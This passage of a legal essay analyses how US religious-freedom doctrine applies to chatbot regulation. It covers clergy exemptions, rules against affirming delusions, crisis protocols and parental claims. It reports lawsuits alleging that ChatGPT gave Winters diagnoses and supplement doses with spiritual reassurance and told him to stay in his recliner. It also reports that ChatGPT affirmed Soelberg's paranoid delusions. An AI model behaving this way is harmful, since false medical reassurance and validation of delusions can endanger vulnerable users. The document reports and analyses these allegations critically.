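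Companies with religious owners can seek exemptions themselves. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the family that owned a craft store chain objected to providing insurance for certain contraceptives, which they believed could cause abortions. The Court held, 5–4, that the federal act protects closely held corporations, because protecting a company's rights protects the people who own and control it. The government had already arranged for religious nonprofits to avoid paying for the coverage, so it had a less restrictive means. The majority thought it unlikely that large publicly traded corporations would often bring such claims.

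A family firm that sells a Christian grief chatbot might succeed in Illinois on the same reasoning, because Illinois law generally lets the word "person" include corporations. The claim would be weaker if venture capital funds owned most of the firm. Courts may also ask whether a belief is sincere, but not whether it is true. If a therapy app facing a fine suddenly added a daily Bible verse and called itself a ministry, the state could challenge its sincerity.

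The widow could sue too, even though the Act does not penalize users. In *Tandon*, the people who wanted to worship at home brought the case. She would have to show that the ban burdens her own religious practice, which is difficult if she can speak to her pastor the next morning. It would be easier for a believer whose nearest clergy are 200 miles away.

Parents have an additional argument under *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), in which the Court ruled for parents who wanted to take their children out of lessons that used storybooks with gay and transgender characters. The Court applied strict scrutiny without first asking whether the school's policy was generally applicable, because the policy threatened the children's religious upbringing. A mother might invoke *Mahmoud* if a state's rules for minors disabled a chatbot that taught her son the catechism. But losing the chatbot would interfere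 less with his upbringing than being taught something she rejects, and she could still teach him herself.

### Does an exemption favor religion?

A secular operator has the opposite complaint, that the exemption favors religion. An unlicensed life coach who counsels the widow for a fee risks a penalty, while an unlicensed minister who gives her much the same advice and adds a psalm does not. The First Amendment also forbids an "establishment of religion", and in *Texas Monthly v. Bullock* (1989) the Court struck down a sales tax exemption that Texas gave only to religious periodicals.

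States may nevertheless lift burdens they have imposed on religious practice. In *Corporation of the Presiding Bishop v. Amos* (1987), the Court upheld an exemption that lets religious employers prefer members of their own faith. At the preschool hearing, the justices were still debating the difference between lifting a burden and granting a favor. Justice Kavanaugh asked whether giving a Jewish soldier Saturdays off is a "favor" or equal treatment, and Justice Jackson worried that the schools wanted "a special rule" (Stanton 2026, *Brett Kavanaugh asks Trump DOJ lawyer if religious exemptions offer "favor"*).

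Illinois's exemption for human clergy would very probably survive, since forbidding pastors to console the bereaved would severely burden religion. The exceptions for peer support and self-help make the clergy exemption easier to defend, because religion is not the only beneficiary, but they weaken the state's position under *Tandon*. A legislature that deleted them to avoid the *Tandon* objection would make the clergy exemption easier to attack as favoring religion.

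The harder problem is that the definition may prefer some religions to others. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Catholic Charities Bureau, Inc. v. Wisconsin Labor & Industry Review Comm'n*. Wisconsin exempted church-controlled organizations from its unemployment tax if they operated mainly for religious purposes. The state's highest court denied the exemption to Catholic Charities, which serves poor and disabled people, because the group neither sought converts nor limited its help to Catholics. Catholic teaching forbids doing either in charitable work. A unanimous Supreme Court held that Wisconsin had preferred some denominations to others based on "theological choices" (quoted in the Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Decides Catholic Charities v. Wisconsin Labor & Industry Review Commission*). The Court applied strict scrutiny and found that the state's distinctions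 fit its aims poorly.

The requirement that counseling be "explicitly faith-based" is vulnerable under this ruling. Some churches believe that they should comfort people without preaching to them. If such a church's lay minister listened to the widow and never mentioned God, the Act's exemption would not cover the conversation, though it would if the minister quoted scripture throughout. Illinois could defend the rule as a way to keep unlicensed therapists from hiding behind a church's name. It could also cite Jackson's concurrence in the Wisconsin case. According to SCOTUSblog, she read a similar federal exemption to depend on what an organization does rather than on its motives. But the majority's reasoning seems to cover Illinois's wording, and a court would probably apply strict scrutiny.

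The list of exempt counselors raises a similar difficulty, because Bahá'ís have no clergy and many Quaker meetings have no pastor. A court could read the phrase "other religious leaders" to include an elder or anyone else whom the group trusts to counsel, but that does not help a faith in which every member has the same duty to console.

A law that prefers human counselors to chatbots is easier to defend. One church may believe that only an ordained person can give spiritual counsel, and another that God can speak through any instrument, so the distinction between humans and chatbots has some theological content. But Illinois drew that distinction because of how software behaves, and applies it to every denomination alike. The Peoria church could cite *Catholic Charities*, but it would do better to rely on *Tandon*.

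Nonbelievers can also object. In *Center for Inquiry v. Marion Circuit Court Clerk* (2014), the Seventh Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in Illinois, considered an Indiana law that let clergy but not secular humanist celebrants conduct weddings. It held that the state could not favor religious groups over a secular one that plays the same part in its members' lives. A humanist chaplain who counsels grieving atheists in Chicago could make the same argument against the words "faith-based" in the exemption. A judge would almost certainly extend the exemption to the chaplain rather than take it away from pastors.

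### Why religious objectors plead free speech

Many believers now leave religion out of their main legal argument. *A Short Take on Chiles v. Salazar* (Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) calls *Chiles* a religious freedom case disguised as a speech case and places it in an old line of such cases. In *Barnette*, the children who refused to salute the flag were Jehovah's Witnesses, and the Court ruled for them on speech grounds three years after rejecting the same objection as a religious claim.

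In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the web designer Lorie Smith objected on religious grounds to making websites for same-sex weddings. She asked the Court to consider both speech and religion, but it took only the speech question. It held, six to three, that Colorado could not compel her to create expressive designs she disagreed with.

Kaley Chiles also made a religious claim. According to Oyez, she sued under both the Free Speech and the Free Exercise Clauses and said that Colorado's ban kept her from counseling in line with her own and her clients' convictions. The Tenth Circuit rejected both claims, and her petition to the Supreme Court raised only speech, according to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court Hears Oral Arguments in Conversion Therapy Ban Case on Tuesday* (2025). The justices never ruled on the religious claim, so the Tenth Circuit's rejection of it stands. A commentary in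 Deseret News explains her choice by noting that a neutral law like Colorado's would probably survive a religious challenge under *Smith*, whereas treating it as a restriction on speech brought the strictest review.

The choice is less obvious for a chatbot. Chiles was plainly speaking, but a church that brings a speech claim must first persuade a court that its chatbot's output is somebody's speech or that its members have a right to receive it. The pastor who wrote the instructions has a better claim to be the speaker than most developers do, but he did not write the reply to the widow. The religious claim avoids this dispute because religious exercise need not be speech. In *Lukumi*, for example, it was animal sacrifice. A judge who held, as Conway was inclined to, that a language model's words are not speech would still have to decide whether Illinois had burdened the church's ministry.

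Suppose the church's youth chatbot in New York tells a shy 15-year-old that God made her wonderful and that her gifts are extraordinary. The state's ban on flattering minors might cover that reply. The church's free speech objection, that flattery bans discriminate by viewpoint, would be stronger than any religious argument. New York has no religious freedom statute, and the ban's exceptions, for customer service chatbots and similar tools, are poor comparators under *Tandon* because those tools pose little risk of emotional dependence.

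In Illinois, the church should bring both a free speech claim and a claim under the state's religious freedom act, since they lead to different results. If it won on speech, the reasoning would help Ash Therapy and other secular companies challenge the ban. If it won under the act, Illinois could still enforce the ban against everyone without a sincere religious reason to be exempt.

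## A pastor's suit against OpenAI: rules that turn on whether a belief is true

The church in Peoria would build its chatbot to talk about God, but ChatGPT can start doing so unasked because it adapts to what a user has told it. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor who lives in Florida, sued OpenAI over medical advice that he says ChatGPT mixed with spiritual guidance until he nearly died. His suit raises the question of how far a court or legislature may judge a chatbot's words when some of them are religious.

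### Winters's illness and ChatGPT's advice

Winters, 55, began using ChatGPT in June 2024 for everyday questions and help with Bible texts. He also had a gut disorder and chronic prostatitis, and he felt that doctors had dismissed him. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT at first told him to consult a health care provider, but it did so less often as the conversations grew longer and more personal. By March 2025 it was setting doses of supplements for him. Its memory feature had stored that he wanted to trust God more.

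On June 8, 2025, Winters became so dizzy that he had to abandon a sermon. Emergency medics thought he was stable. ChatGPT told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and that he was right to stay in his recliner. Two days later he could not stand. He crawled to the bathroom and sent ChatGPT a photograph showing how far he was from the chair, and it explained how to scoot back.

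The complaint quotes many replies that combine medicine and faith. ChatGPT called a set of stretches and breathing exercises "a form of worship". When Winters thought of withdrawing from other people, it answered that "even Jesus needed a garden". On the day he collapsed, he asked about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT told him that it was "not something dangerous" and that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail". On July 13 doctors found massive blood clots in both his lungs, which they attributed to lack of movement. One doctor wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

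No court has tested this account, and OpenAI can dispute what caused the injury. Winters's doctors thought small clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. If so, the illness began before ChatGPT endorsed the recliner, and his better argument is that ChatGPT's reassurance delayed treatment. OpenAI could also point out that members of his church had urged him to go to the hospital.

### The claims and OpenAI's answer

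Winters brings eight claims. Four allege, under strict liability and negligence, that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively and failed to warn users. The other four allege unlicensed practice of medicine, unfair business practices, personal carelessness by Sam Altman in rushing the safety tests, and a violation of the privacy right in California's constitution. The privacy claim is the most unusual, because it treats ChatGPT's influence on Winters's decisions as an intrusion into his mind.

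The licensing claim relies partly on a California statute that forbids AI systems from implying that a licensed person is giving the care. That statute took effect in January 2026, almost six months after the embolism, so Winters has to rely mainly on the older ban on practicing medicine without a license. That ban exempts treatment by prayer, but OpenAI would have difficulty describing a schedule of supplements and antidepressants as prayer.

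Besides damages, Winters wants the court to make ChatGPT end conversations when a user needs immediate medical help and refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment. He also wants OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o and to suspend ChatGPT Health until outside auditors find it safe. Several of these orders would restrain future replies, as would the injunction Florida requested.

MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never be a substitute for medical care. That is a weak defense to the design claims, because a manufacturer must consider foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. According to the complaint, OpenAI has acknowledged that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health.

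The court has joined the case to the coordinated suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to *AI in Health Care*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. That proceeding had grown from about a dozen cases to 33 by December 1 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). In July the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). No ruling on Winters's claims had been reported by early December.

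### What a jury may decide

The leading case on judging religious claims is *United States v. Ballard* (1944). Guy Ballard, his wife Edna and their son Donald led the "I Am" movement, which taught that Guy was a divine messenger and that the family could heal diseases doctors called incurable. After Guy died, federal prosecutors charged Edna and Donald with using the mail to defraud their followers. The trial judge told jurors to ignore whether the teachings were true and decide only whether the defendants honestly believed them. The Supreme Court approved that instruction, five to four. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that people "may not be put to the proof of their religious doctrines or beliefs".

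Chief Justice Harlan Stone, dissenting, thought prosecutors should be free to prove that the Ballards had never cured anybody. Justice Robert Jackson, who also dissented, would have dismissed the case because he doubted that jurors could judge whether someone believes a doctrine without asking whether it is believable.

Winters's suit doesn't require a jury to decide whether a religious belief is true, which *Ballard* forbids. Jurors can hear from doctors about whether a man with groin tenderness, weeks of dizziness and little movement needs an urgent examination. They can decide whether a careful company would have made its chatbot tell him so, and whether an earlier examination would have found the clots. None of the eight claims depends on whether God designed the body to recover. Jurors may still hear the chatbot's religious replies as evidence of why Winters trusted its medical ones.

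Some statements are both religious and medical. When ChatGPT praised Winters for being "faithful in the recliner", it was also telling him to stay there. A court can judge whether that instruction was dangerous without judging the theology. California's highest court took this approach in *Walker v. Superior Court* (1988), where a Christian Scientist had treated her four-year-old daughter's meningitis with prayer and the child died. The court let a manslaughter prosecution proceed without deciding whether prayer heals.

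OpenAI might prefer to compare ChatGPT to a pastor. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, also from 1988, the same court refused to hold church counselors liable for failing to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist. But the court relied partly on the legislature's decision to exempt clergy from licensing, and no such exemption covers ChatGPT. Winters also objects to the diagnoses and doses he received, not only to the missing referrals.

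The privacy claim comes closest to raising a religious question. Preachers also try to change what people think and do, so a jury that punished spiritual persuasion as an invasion of the mind would threaten churches as well as chatbots. A third California decision from 1988, *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association*, suggests a limit. It allowed former members of the Unification Church to sue over recruiters' lies about which group they represented, but not over a warning that leaving would bring damnation. By that reasoning, Winters could claim that ChatGPT posed as a competent medical adviser, but not that it misused the story of Jesus in the garden.

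### Rules against affirming delusions

Other plaintiffs in San Francisco allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, and a legislature might respond by forbidding chatbots to affirm users' delusions. Such a rule would raise the same viewpoint problem as the bans on validation, and a further problem when the belief is religious.

Officials can easily judge whether some beliefs are true. A complaint filed in San Francisco in April 2026 alleges that GPT-4o led a 53-year-old entrepreneur to believe he had found a cure for sleep apnea, and an expert could test whether the cure works. The case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, is harder. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, suits over the deaths allege that ChatGPT agreed that his mother was spying on him and convinced him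 that he was a "warrior with divine purpose". A jury may decide whether she was spying, but *Ballard* bars it from deciding whether he had a divine purpose.

The state could reply that its rule regulates a chatbot's output and doesn't punish anyone for their beliefs, whereas the Ballards faced prison for their own teachings. That difference is real, but to find that a chatbot affirmed a delusion, an official must still find that the user's belief was a delusion.

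Psychiatry seems to offer a solution. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, defines a delusion as a false belief held firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary. It excludes beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith, which keeps psychiatrists from diagnosing people merely for believing in miracles or an afterlife. A psychiatrist also interviews the patient, sees how well he is coping, and can revise the diagnosis later.

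If a statute copied the definition, officials would have to decide which groups count as a subculture and what their members accept. A Spiritualist who told a chatbot that she talks to her dead grandmother every evening would fall within the exclusion, but a woman who came to the same belief alone might not.

The Supreme Court has refused to make religious freedom depend on whether other believers agree. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), a Jehovah's Witness quit his job because he would not make tank turrets, although another Witness at the factory found the work acceptable. The Court ruled that Indiana could not deny him unemployment benefits for following his own understanding of the faith. In *Frazee v. Illinois Department of Employment Security* (1989), it extended the same protection to a man who refused to work on Sundays for religious reasons but belonged to no church.

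A legislature could exempt all religious beliefs, whether or not other people hold them. Officials would then have to decide whether Soelberg's idea of himself as a warrior was religious, and if it was, the chatbot could keep encouraging it. The rule would protect a user with delusions about the CIA but not one with delusions about angels.

### A user who says that God is speaking to him

Suppose a man tells a companion chatbot that God has begun speaking to him. His state forbids chatbots to affirm delusions and uses the psychiatric definition of a delusion.

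To comply, the operator needs to know what his church teaches. Many Pentecostals expect God to speak to them, and DSM-5 notes that hearing God's voice is a normal religious experience in some cultures. The chatbot would have to ask about his denomination, and if the attorney general investigated, officials would have to decide whether his church accepts messages of that kind. A cautious operator would have its chatbot express doubt to every user who mentioned hearing from God, including those who are well. The rule could also fail to protect a man in danger. If his church teaches that God calls people to long fasts, his belief is not a delusion under the definition, so the rule would let the chatbot praise his faith on his third day without water.

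A second state bases its rule on signs of danger. If a user describes a plan to hurt himself or someone else, or a medical emergency, the operator must show him how to get help, and the chatbot may not encourage the dangerous act.

If the man says God told him to forgive his brother, this rule requires nothing of the operator. The chatbot may agree that the voice is God's, doubt it, or ask what it sounds like. If he adds that God wants him to drive to his brother's house with a gun, the operator must act. It would have the same duty if he said the order came from his neighbor's radio, so nobody has to decide who is speaking to him.

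Civil commitment law already separates illness from danger in much this way. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the Supreme Court held that Florida could not keep a man in a mental hospital merely because he was mentally ill if he was not dangerous and could live safely outside it. The crisis protocols that states require for companion chatbots also depend on what a user says about self-harm, not why he says it.

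Defenders of crisis rules can therefore correctly say that rules on threats and emergencies require no judgment about belief. But deciding what counts as danger can raise religious questions. An adult Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion is making a lawful choice that may kill him. If a rule forbade a chatbot to support his decision, the state would be taking a side against his faith. A rule that only required the chatbot to display emergency contacts would leave the choice to him. Drafters would also need a medical threshold for fasting, so that a healthy Muslim who mentions the Ramadan fast does not get a crisis message.

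Most current crisis rules would not have helped Winters, because they concern suicide and self-harm. A rule on medical emergencies could have applied when he sent the photograph from the floor, but the chatbot might not have recognized the emergency. In a Mount Sinai evaluation that ArentFox Schiff describes, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, and its crisis message failed to appear in 10 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts. Winters proposes that ChatGPT end the conversation in an emergency, but a man lying on the floor may need it to keep telling him to call for help. A rule that required the chatbot to give an emergency number and let the conversation continue would be safer for him, and easier to defend as a disclosure requirement.

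### Parents and *Mahmoud v. Taylor*

Some parents object when a chatbot affirms a child's religious doubts. If a 13-year-old from a devout family tells ChatGPT that she is no longer sure God exists, and it replies that her doubts are healthy, her parents might cite *Mahmoud*, the 2025 case about storybooks with gay and transgender characters.

Montgomery County, Maryland, at first let parents take their children out of the storybook lessons, then stopped. Muslim and Christian parents sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them six to three. Justice Alito wrote that a government burdens parents' religious exercise when it puts children in lessons that pose "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs their parents want to pass on. He drew on *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), which let Amish parents keep their children out of high school. The Court ordered the county to give the parents notice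 and let them withdraw their children while the case continued. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, argued that exposure to ideas a family rejects does not burden its religion.

*Mahmoud* gives the girl's parents no claim against OpenAI, because the Free Exercise Clause does not bind private companies. The case also does not require the state to silence the chatbot for them. A law against contradicting a family's religion would make officials learn each family's doctrine and would favor religious belief over doubt.

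The parents would have a better claim if a state *required* chatbots to affirm children's doubts. The state could reply that Maryland requires children to attend school, but nobody requires them to use a companion chatbot. The parents could answer that if every chatbot had to give the same message, they could avoid it only by giving up chatbots altogether.

They would have their strongest case if a public school made the girl use a chatbot for class. The school would be responsible for the assignment, and she could not just close the app. The remedy in *Mahmoud* would also be hard to apply, because a teacher can tell parents which storybook the class will read, but not what a chatbot will say when a child asks it about God. The school could limit the chatbot to algebra or offer the girl the same exercise on paper.
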